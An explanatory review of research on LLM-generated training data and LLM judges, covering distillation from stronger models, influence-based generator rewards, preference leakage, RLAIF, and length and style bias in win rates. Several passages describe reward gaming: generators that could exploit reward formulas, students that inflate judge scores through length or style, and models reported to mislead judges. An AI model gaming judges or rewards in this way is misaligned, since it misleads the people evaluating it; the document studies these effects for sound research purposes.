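|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 27.0 | 19.7 | not reported |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9 | 22.8 | 24.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9 | 19.8 | 24.5 |

The strongest model's answers produced the weakest student by a small margin, and the middle model's answers produced the best. The middle model's answers may have worked best because they came from the same model family as the student and were closer to what it could already write. The 3.1-point gap between the best and worst students is larger than sampling error alone would usually produce, but the order of the two lower-scoring students could easily be chance.

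*Ask to Distill* reports a similar result in programming. A student with 4 billion parameters averaged 39.6 when it learned from a model of its own size that scored 41.8, but only 35.7 when it learned from a 30-billion-parameter model that scored 50.0. A grader that compares answers on correctness would favour the stronger model in both studies.

The last stage of the CL-bench study was reinforcement learning, with a judge's rubric scores as the reward. This raised the best student's score from 22.8 to 24.6 and the score of the student trained on GLM-5.2's answers from 19.8 to 24.5, which almost closed the gap. When the student had not been fine-tuned first, the same reinforcement learning raised its score from 13.7 to only 16.9.

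The gains did not extend to every measure. On CL-bench Life, a companion benchmark about everyday situations, the score of the student trained on GLM-5.2's answers fell from 10.4 to 9.1, while the other student's score rose from 12.6 to 13.8. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the best student's median answer from 1,492 to 2,569 tokens and made that student fail criteria about avoiding invented facts more often. Its score on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning, fell from 63.8 to 51.8, still above the 47.4 it scored before any training.

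### What grading one example at a time misses

The training value of an example depends on the rest of the dataset. Adding an example e to a dataset D contributes

V(D with e) − V(D)

Suppose each of two examples on converting temperatures would raise a student's score by 2 points on its own, but the two together would raise it by 2.1. Once the first is in the dataset, the second adds only 0.1 points, however high its grade.

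A dataset can also lack variety because one model wrote all of it. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, took the questions in Dolly, a dataset of about 15,000 human-written questions and answers, and had language models write new answers. In one version, a single Llama model answered every question. In another, four models from different companies each answered some of the questions. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on each version and on the human answers, then had the fine-tuned models answer about 1,500 new questions.

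They used perplexity to measure how predictable the new answers were to Llama before fine-tuning. A perplexity of 1 would mean that Llama could predict every token with certainty. In the table, the models that wrote the training answers were about the same size as the student.

| Who wrote the training answers | Perplexity, 8B student | Perplexity, 70B student |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.30 | 1.20 |
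| One Llama model | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Four models | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| People | 2.68 | 2.41 |

Training on one model's answers made the students more predictable. Students trained on four models' answers became less predictable, and they were better at predicting human-written text than those trained on one model's. A judge scoring each answer separately could not detect this difference between the datasets.

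Some of the effect may come from which models wrote the answers rather than how many did. In the table's single-model case, the student was fine-tuned on its own answers. But when the much larger Llama 3.1 405B wrote all the answers, the 70B student's perplexity was still only 1.17, compared with 1.42 when four large models wrote them. So self-imitation can't be the whole explanation, although two Llama models may still write alike. The team also didn't measure task accuracy in this experiment, and less predictable text isn't necessarily better.

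Selecting for variety doesn't always help either. Kessler and colleagues tested two methods for keeping the seed questions varied, and neither did much better than random selection. They suggest that the generator already adds so much random variation that selecting for more may not help.

### Rewarding the generator for its effect on a student

If grades are a poor guide to training value, a developer can train the generator on a measure of the student's progress instead. Li, Yu and Xiong (2024), in *Montessori-Instruct*, did this with the student's loss on a reference set of good examples:

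influence = loss on the reference set before training on the example − loss after one training step on it

If the loss falls from 1.200 to 1.197, the influence is +0.003. If it rises, the influence is negative. The method has four steps:

1. The student trains briefly on 1,000 synthetic examples.
2. The generator, Llama 3 8B Instruct, writes about 10,000 examples. For each one, a program loads the same copy of the student, trains it for one step on that example and measures the influence.
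3. The team pairs instructions that the generator wrote from the same prompt, one with positive influence and one with negative. DPO trains the generator on 6,792 such pairs.
4. The trained generator writes 10,000 new examples, and the student trains on those.

Li and colleagues also trained a generator in the same way on GPT-4o's ratings of the examples, so grades and influence can be compared directly. The student in the table is Llama 3 8B. The win rate is corrected for length and measured against a student trained on the untrained generator's data. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge for both the win rate and MT-Bench. The last column is the average score on five tests with known answers, which cover general knowledge, science, mathematics and common sense.

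| Signal used to train the generator | Win rate | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Tests with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 6.49 | 58.8 |
| GPT-4o's ratings | 53.4% | 6.73 | 58.9 |
| Influence on the student | 54.9% | 6.90 | 59.2 |

Selecting examples by influence worked better than selecting them by rating, but mostly on the tests where an LLM judge scored the students. On the tests with known answers, all three methods scored within half a point of each other. A second round of training raised the win rate for influence to 56.8%.

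An example's influence can differ from its grade. Among the printed examples, a correct translation of "the hotel room was comfortable and clean" into Spanish had negative influence, while a script for a public announcement about recycling had positive influence. The trained generator wrote longer, more complex instructions and fewer requests to translate or calculate.

The method is slow mainly because each example needs a separate training step and test. Including the generator's training, it took 5.84 seconds per example, compared with 0.49 for plain generation. For 10,000 examples, that is about 16 hours instead of 1.4. Measuring influence on a smaller student reduces the computation. A generator trained to suit a student with 1.1 billion parameters also wrote data that improved four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters more than ordinary Self-Instruct data did. This suggests that much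 of what the generator learned was not specific to the student.

A generator could exploit this reward by imitating the reference set. The set came from Alpaca instructions with answers by GPT-4, so an example can get a high score by making the student write more like GPT-4, much as in *Instruction Mining*. Examples that teach a skill the reference set rarely tests get low scores, even if the skill is useful elsewhere. The formula also doesn't penalise repetition, since ten near-copies of a helpful example would each have positive influence when measured alone. The team removed instructions that overlapped too much, as Self-Instruct does, but that rule is separate from the reward. They did not report the generator exploiting any of these weaknesses.

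### Rewarding questions on which a teacher can help

*Ask to Distill* avoids a training step for each example. Its generator writes only questions. The student answers them and learns to match the probabilities that a second model, the teacher, gives for each next token. A question is useful in this set-up if the teacher's probabilities differ from the student's in ways the student can learn from.

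At each token t of the student's answer, the program computes two numbers. The disagreement δ is the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's probabilities, calculated over the 16 tokens that each considers most likely. The compatibility ω is the total probability that the teacher gives to the student's own top 16. It is low if the teacher prefers tokens that the student would hardly consider. The score for the token is

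s = min(δ / δ_ref, 1) × ω

where δ_ref is a fixed reference value for a large disagreement. For an answer of L tokens, the generator's reward is

R = length factor × diversity factor × (sum of s over all tokens) / √L

The length factor falls from 1 towards 0.7 as the answer approaches the limit of 7,168 tokens. The diversity factor is 1 minus the share of the current batch that belongs to the same group of similar questions. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens with an average s of 0.18, and four of the batch's 64 questions are in its group. The reward is

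0.958 × 0.9375 × 180 / 31.6 = 5.1

If all 64 questions were in one group, the reward would be zero. The reward therefore depends on what else the generator has written, unlike a score for a single example.

The table gives the students' average scores on six benchmarks with checkable answers. Each student learned from its teacher in the same way, and only the source of the questions changed.

| Field and student | Untrained generator | Existing question set | Trained generator |
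|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3 1.7B | 41.1 | 43.0 | 46.2 |
| Mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 48.2 | 50.5 | 51.6 |
| Mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 60.8 | 62.9 | 64.5 |
| Programming, Qwen3 4B with a 4B teacher | 33.5 | 34.5 | 39.6 |
| Programming, Qwen3 4B with a 30B teacher | 29.5 | 30.2 | 35.7 |
| Programming, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 19.8 | 20.2 | 21.2 |

The trained generator's questions gave the best results for every student, averaged over three runs. The team used one of the six benchmarks in each field to choose which version of each student to report, so the averages are slightly inflated for all the methods.

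They also tested whether the token scores predict training value in existing mathematics questions. They sorted about 16,500 questions into five groups by average s and trained student models on each group with the same number of tokens. Average accuracy was 41.1% for the lowest-scoring group, 43.5% for the second-highest and 43.1% for the highest. Higher-scoring questions were therefore more useful up to a point, but choosing the highest-scoring group brought no further gain.

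Without the diversity factor, accuracy on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, fell from 35.8% to 29.8%, and accuracy on the 2024 edition fell by 4.2 points. Each edition has only 30 problems, but accuracy fell on all three that the team used.

To score a candidate question, the student has to write a full answer and the teacher has to process it. Training the generator took 60 steps with 64 questions each, or 3,840 answers. The reported comparisons of training efficiency don't include this computation. Repeating the procedure twice as the student improved added only 0.4 points to the 11.5 gained in the first round.

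The reward still favours long answers. If the answer in the worked example grew to 4,000 tokens with the same average s, the reward would rise from 5.1 to 8.9 despite the length penalty. In practice, the generator's questions led to answers about 20% shorter than those to existing questions. A generator could also easily evade the diversity factor by reusing one problem with a new story each time, because the factor compares the wording of questions and, at the reported threshold, groups only those that are nearly identical. The reward does not check whether a question has an answer or whether the teacher's preferred tokens are correct, so a confusing question that both models get wrong in different ways could score as highly as a good one.

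## When the trained model scores higher, is it better or only closer to the judge's taste?

Developers often use one model, or several related ones, to write training data, grade it and evaluate the student. In the LM-Mixup experiments, for instance, GPT-4o-mini wrote the generator's training examples, supplied the ratings used in the generator's reward and then rated its output. Suppose such a model favors bulleted answers that end with a summary. It will tend to write such answers, grade them highly and score the student higher for producing them, even if users find them no more helpful than the student's earlier answers.

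### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much a judge favours student models trained on text it wrote. In *Preference Leakage*, they named the effect after data leakage, in which test questions end up in training data.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each served as both generator and judge. As generators, they answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions. The team fine-tuned two student models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, separately on each set of answers. They used the plain pretrained versions because the chat versions might already have picked up another model's style. The judges then compared the students' answers in pairs on two chat benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions).

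Let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student trained on model i's answers. For two models A and B, the preference leakage score is

½ × [ (W(A, A) − M_A) / M_A + (W(B, B) − M_B) / M_B ]

where M_A is the average of the win rates that the two judges give to A's student, and M_B is the same average for B's student.

Suppose A gives its own student a win rate of 60% and B gives that student 40%. If there are no ties, B's student gets 40% from A and 60% from B. Each student averages 50%, so the score is ½ × (10/50 + 10/50) = 20%, equal to the gap between the two judges' figures. The same gap gives a higher score when one student is clearly better. If A's student gets 30% from A and 10% from B, the students average 20% and 80%, and the score is ½ × (10/20 + 10/80) = 31%.

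| Student | Generators and judges | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% | 16.4% |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 37.1% | 18.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 25.4% | 18.4% | 21.9% |
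| Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | 1.0% | 2.3% | 1.7% |

The choice of judge could decide which student won. For Mistral on AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o gave its own student 55.1% of the wins, while Gemini gave that student 36.8%. A developer relying on either judge would have concluded that the judge itself wrote the better training data.

The score shows that each of the two judges rates its own students higher than the other judge does, but not which judge is biased. To find out, Li and colleagues had three people compare answers to 100 of the questions. By that comparison, Gemini favoured its own students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama.

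The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama are ambiguous too. The two judges may have scored each other's students fairly, or they may favor the same kinds of answers. In the second case, Llama would be a poor independent check on a student trained on GPT-4o's answers.

### How the judge's taste reaches the student

The generator and the judge don't have to be the same model. The table gives average scores for Mistral with GPT-4o and Gemini models.

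| Relation between generator and judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator fine-tuned on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Two models from the same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Two models from different series of one family, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

In the second row, one Mistral model trained on the judge's answers and then wrote the training data for a second Mistral model. The judge favoured the second model almost as much as one trained directly on the judge's answers. A model trained on a public dataset could therefore pick up a judge's style without its developer knowing where the style came from.

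Leakage rose with the share of the judge's text in the training data. Li and colleagues tested shares of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%, with the rest written by humans or other models, and found no safe threshold. Small students usually showed more leakage than large ones. The average leakage score was 26.8% for a Llama 3 student with 1 billion parameters and 23.4% for one with 8 billion, although leakage in the Qwen 2.5 family peaked at 3 billion. The team suggests that small models learn mainly the surface features that recur in every example.

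The training method mattered more than the student's size. When the judge only chose between answers that other models had written, and the student learned from those choices through DPO, the score was 5.2% instead of 23.6%. A judge therefore seems to influence a student much less by grading data than by writing it, at least in one short round of training.

The judges favoured their own students' answers even though they did no better than guessing when Li and colleagues asked them to identify those answers. A small classifier trained for the task identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the answers carried traces of their source. To remove some of these traces, the team had Qwen3 8B rewrite the answers without changing their meaning. The bias score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the rewriting neutralised style and to 9.8% when it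 neutralised format. Part of that drop may have come from using one model to rewrite everything, which also makes the answers more alike.

Li and colleagues also tried to correct the judge. They collected pairs in which one answer came from a student related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca, and people had already chosen the better answer. GPT-4 then judged the same pairs. Their measure, error bias, compares two kinds of mistake:

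error bias = share of pairs lost by the related student in which GPT-4 prefers it − share of pairs won by the related student in which GPT-4 rejects it

An unbiased judge would have an error bias of about zero, because it would make both mistakes equally often. GPT-4's was 17.8, compared with 18.3 when it was told to be impartial and 15.6 when it was told to reason step by step. Only contextual calibration, which estimates the bias from similar comparisons set aside beforehand and subtracts it, helped much. It reduced the error bias to 7.3, about two-fifths of the original, but it requires suitable extra data.

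### When the critic also writes the training data

AI feedback can also look more useful than it is if the model giving the feedback is stronger than the one that wrote the fine-tuning data. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) tested this with about 46,000 instructions from ShareGPT, a dataset with answers by GPT-3.5. In its setup, a teacher writes the answers for fine-tuning, a critic chooses between pairs of answers for DPO, and an evaluator scores the finished student. In the main experiment, GPT-4 was both critic and evaluator, with the same prompt for both roles. The evaluator compared each student's answers with those of an older OpenAI model on the 805 AlpacaEval instructions.

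The team compared three ways of training a student:

1. GPT-3.5 was the teacher for 10% of the instructions, and GPT-4 gave feedback on the other 90%. Compared with fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers alone, this could raise the win rate by more than ten points.
2. GPT-4 was the teacher for all the instructions and gave no feedback. This did as well as the first method or better with every base model.
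3. GPT-4 was the teacher for 10% of the instructions and the critic for the rest. This did little or no better than the second method.

The results were similar with Anthropic's Claude in place of GPT-4. Much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback therefore came from using a stronger model, and training the student on that model's answers could provide the same benefit.

To explain this, Sharma and colleagues simulated a choice among 100 actions ranked by reward. The teacher usually picked actions around the 80th percentile and the student around the 40th. The student learned from feedback to prefer the better of its own choices, but hardly any of its choices were as good as the teacher's, so imitating the teacher worked better. This explanation fits the first method, in which the student never saw an answer by GPT-4. It fits the third less well, because each pair included one of GPT-4's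 answers.

Using GPT-4 as both critic and evaluator could have biased the comparison in either direction, so feedback's failure to win is weaker evidence against it than it seems. The setup should have favoured feedback, because those students trained on exactly the preferences that the test measured. But Li and colleagues later found that a judge inflates scores far more for students that copied its answers than for students that learned from its choices. GPT-4 may therefore have overrated the students that imitated it, and an unrelated evaluator might have ranked the methods differently.

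Sharma and colleagues limit their claim to the way developers were using AI feedback at the time. They expected AI feedback to help more if the pairs included better answers than the student could already write. They also found that the base model mattered more than the source of the pairs. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% with pairs built from its own answers and 68.5% with pairs from Llama 7B's, while Llama 7B stayed below 48% with either.

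### Gains that people confirmed

The best evidence from human raters in favour of AI feedback is older. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful and harmless conversations. For each task, they trained one reward model on human comparisons and another on comparisons by the largest PaLM 2, then used reinforcement learning with each. People ranked about 2,000 sets of the resulting answers, with three raters per set.

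The trained models wrote longer summaries on average, at 164 characters after RLAIF and 161 after RLHF, compared with 132 for the starting model. To correct for this, Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the raters' choice from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate when the lengths are equal.

| Comparison | Win rate | Corrected for length |
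|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLAIF against the starting model | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: RLHF against the starting model | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF against the starting model | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLHF against the starting model | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF against RLHF | 52% | 50% |

AI feedback did about as well as human feedback on both tasks and better on harmlessness, where raters judged 88% of the RLAIF model's responses harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the starting model. The raters were people, so a shared taste between two language models can't explain these results.

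But length explains some of these gains. When the team corrected for it, the summarising model's win rate fell from 71% to 59%, while the dialogue model's hardly changed. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of feedback gave a meaningful improvement after the same correction. Human raters also like longer answers, so replacing the judge with people doesn't remove that bias.

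In one version, the starting model itself scored each response from 1 to 10 during training, and people preferred the trained model's dialogue 66% of the time. This weakens the idea that AI feedback helps only when it comes from a stronger model. For summaries, though, the main comparison leaves Sharma and colleagues' question open, because it includes no student model trained on summaries written by the largest PaLM 2.

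### Gains on tests with fixed answers

More recent evidence comes from tests that need no judge. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, used DPO to train OLMo 2 1B, a small open model that was already instruction-tuned. They trained it on an existing dataset in which many models wrote the answers and an LLM judge ranked them. For comparison, they had pairs of models answer the same prompts and always labelled the larger model's answer as better, without a judge.

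| Test | Before DPO | Change with judge-ranked pairs | Average change with size-ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (constraints a program can check) | 61.63 | +7.79 | −0.31 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 26.93 | +4.53 | +0.34 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 14.60 | +0.60 | −1.12 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 51.86 | +6.29 | +0.50 |
| Average | 38.75 | +4.80 | −0.14 |

A student can't earn these points by appealing to a judge's taste, so the judge-ranked data produced a real gain. The student had already been instruction-tuned, so feedback can still add something after a student has learned from good answers. But the experiment didn't include a student fine-tuned on the best answers in the same dataset, the equivalent of Sharma and colleagues' baseline.

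The size-ranked pairs failed even though the larger models wrote better answers. Curci and colleagues blame stylistic shortcuts. If a feature such as bold text appears in a share p of the preferred answers and a share q of the rejected ones, and the two models write independently, a classifier that looks only at this feature picks the preferred answer with accuracy

½ + ½ × |p − q|

If the larger model uses bold text in 90% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, the classifier is right 80% of the time. A student can then satisfy the training objective by learning to use bold text. With answers from many models, a feature like bold text appears in the preferred answer in some pairs and in the rejected answer in others, so learning to use it helps the student less.

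The data supports this explanation. One Qwen3 model's answers were longer than a smaller Qwen3 model's in 82% of pairs, while the preferred answer was longer in 55% of the judge-ranked pairs. For one of two model pairs examined on GSM8K, formatting alone perfectly separated preferred from rejected answers. Student models trained on data from a single pair of models learned to tell preferred from rejected answers much more accurately, but their test scores barely changed.

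The team also drew answers from nine models, roughly the same ones as in the original dataset, and ranked the answers by their models' benchmark scores. With this data, Gemma 2 2B gained an average of 2.00 points over a wider set of tests, compared with 0.82 with single pairs, and Qwen 2 1.5B gained 1.45, compared with 0.55. These gains were still well below those from the judge-ranked data, so the judge's choices probably contributed something beyond variety.

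Judge rankings can contain shortcuts too, if the judge consistently ranks responses with a particular feature higher. Reward models trained on those rankings may strengthen this bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) concludes that they often turn weak stylistic patterns in their training data into much stronger preferences.

### Longer answers and higher win rates

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had one model write answers, grade them and train on the results. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of grading. This model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them from 0 to 5. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a pair for DPO. The trained model then repeated the process. GPT-4 compared each version's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

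| Measure | First model | After one round of DPO | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| GSM8K | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 57.5 | 54.5 | 53.1 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 35.5 | 33.1 | 31.9 |
| MMLU (knowledge in many subjects) | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.4 |

The win rate doubled while the answers became 2.3 times as long, and scores fell slightly on three of the four tests with known answers. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed to the higher win rate. In their own blind comparison of answers to 50 instructions, they preferred later versions by a growing margin over a model with ordinary fine-tuning. But with 50 comparisons, the sampling error on a win rate is up to 14 percentage points either way, and they may also have preferred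 longer answers.

The model probably learned to write answers that people prefer, but there is no sign that it learned more facts or better reasoning. Yuan and colleagues similarly write that their method mainly helps a model use the knowledge it already has. A later variant, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), has the model judge single steps of a mathematical solution instead of whole answers.

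*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a way to correct win rates for answer length. As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it, a logistic regression predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. The corrected win rate is the prediction for answers of equal length. For example, a win rate of 60% corresponds to log-odds of 0.41. If the regression attributes 0.30 of that to longer answers, the remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of 53%.

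The length correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, from 0.93 to 0.98. Researchers still use it, and the 2026 experiments with repaired rubrics reported length-corrected win rates. But the correction doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail. If a model's answers are longer because they now include a necessary warning, it may remove part of a real improvement from the score.

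It also doesn't correct for the rest of a judge's taste. *Style over Substance* (2026) examined a dataset of preferences between machine-written descriptions of emotions. A simple classifier that used only the answers' lengths scored 56.1, and one that used only the names of the models that wrote them scored 65.5. Judges with 7 billion parameters, trained on the text itself, scored 66.5. Restricting the test to answers of similar length made little difference. Describing emotions is an unusually subjective task, but the result shows how much stylistic information can remain after matching for length.

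### Judge scores against knowledge and safety tests

If a judge's score reflects general quality, it should rise along with scores on knowledge, instruction-following and safety. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) tested this with SOS-Bench, a collection of 19 existing benchmarks with known answers and about 152,000 test items. The study compared the scores of Llama 3 8B models, fine-tuned on three datasets, before and after DPO on UltraFeedback's preference pairs.

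| Fine-tuning data | Arena-Hard (LLM judge) | World knowledge | Instruction-following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | +8.1 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Magpie | +22.8 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| UltraChat | +4.6 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

The judge's scores rose most. World knowledge fell slightly every time, but by more than the sampling error. The changes in instruction-following were all within the margin of error of about 3.5 points, and safety improved clearly only with Magpie. Someone who saw only the Arena-Hard results would have thought the Magpie model had become far better, but its clearest other gain was five points on safety.

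Feuer and colleagues also altered the answers of the best-scoring model to see what the judge would penalise. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Making the answers sarcastic without changing the facts lowered it by 96%, and making them as concise as possible lowered it by 63%. Users might reasonably object to sarcasm, but a correct short answer is usually more useful than a long one with a serious error.

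When four judges also rated separate qualities, their style ratings correlated at 0.999 with their overall verdicts, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. This may overstate the influence of style, because each judge gave all its ratings together and a good general impression could have raised its style rating.

Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena's public votes, but only at 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench, two collections of tests with known answers. With so few models, the true correlation with HELM could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9. The public votes also correlated moderately with the two collections, at 0.68 and 0.65, so Arena-Hard's weaker match with them partly reflects a difference between what people like and what such tests measure.

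These judges date from 2023 and 2024, and the best ones in 2026 are far better at detecting factual errors. But the 2026 experiment with a planted bias towards self-praise showed that the pattern has not disappeared. DPO does not always reduce a model's knowledge, however. OLMo 2's score on TruthfulQA rose after training on Curci and colleagues' judge-ranked data, although TruthfulQA covers a much narrower kind of knowledge than SOS-Bench.

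### What each control rules out

Each of these studies controls for some explanations of a higher score and leaves others open.

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A judge unrelated to the generator and the training judge | A preference for text from the judge's own family | Tastes and errors that models from different companies share |
| Human raters who don't know which model wrote an answer | Weaknesses found only in LLM judges, and loyalty to a method | People's own liking for long or confident answers, and errors they can't detect |
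| Matched length | Longer answers as the whole explanation | Format, tone and other features of style |
| A student trained on the critic's own answers | A gain that comes only from access to a stronger model | The evaluator's possible preference for the critic's style |
| Exact-match checks hidden from training | Persuasive wording and appealing style | Everything without a fixed answer |

The easiest control is to use an unrelated judge. *CoEval* (2026), a system for ranking models, excludes any judge made by the same company as the model under test, so a judge's preference for its own company's models can't affect the result. But different companies' models learn from much of the same text. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026), which uses Llama 3 and the Chinese model Yi 1.5, acknowledges that the two models probably share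 training data and therefore social assumptions. An unrelated judge also doesn't protect against a model that has learned to mislead judges in general, as the Llama models trained against reasoning judges did.

People noticed that trick at once, which is the main argument for using human raters. But human raters are less reliable on answers that take expertise or patience to check, such as a medical dosage or a long calculation. Small samples are also a problem. It takes about 400 comparisons to reduce the sampling error on a win rate to five points, so the blind ratings on 252 instructions in REFINE-AF could detect only a fairly large difference.

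Comparing the trained model with a student trained on the critic's own answers shows whether the grading was worth doing. The evaluator should be unrelated to the critic, because otherwise the student may score well only because it imitates the judge. This baseline matters less when the critic is no stronger than the student, because there is little to gain from imitation.

Exact-match checks are the hardest to fool, as Zhou's hidden answer key showed, but they can still mislead slightly. A student that learns to put its final answer where the program looks will score higher without solving more problems. To detect this, a developer can have a person or a more flexible program recheck the answers marked wrong before training and count how many were correct but badly formatted.

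Tasks such as writing letters or giving advice have no answer key, so a developer has to combine weaker controls. One workable test is to have blind raters compare answers of similar length from the new student and from a student trained on the critic's answers, while a separate set of factual questions checks that the new student hasn't lost knowledge. If the raters prefer the new student and its factual scores hold steady, a taste shared among models no longer plausibly explains the gain. The raters' own taste still could, and the most direct way to reduce its influence is to have them use the answers, for example by sending the letter or following the advice, and judge the result.
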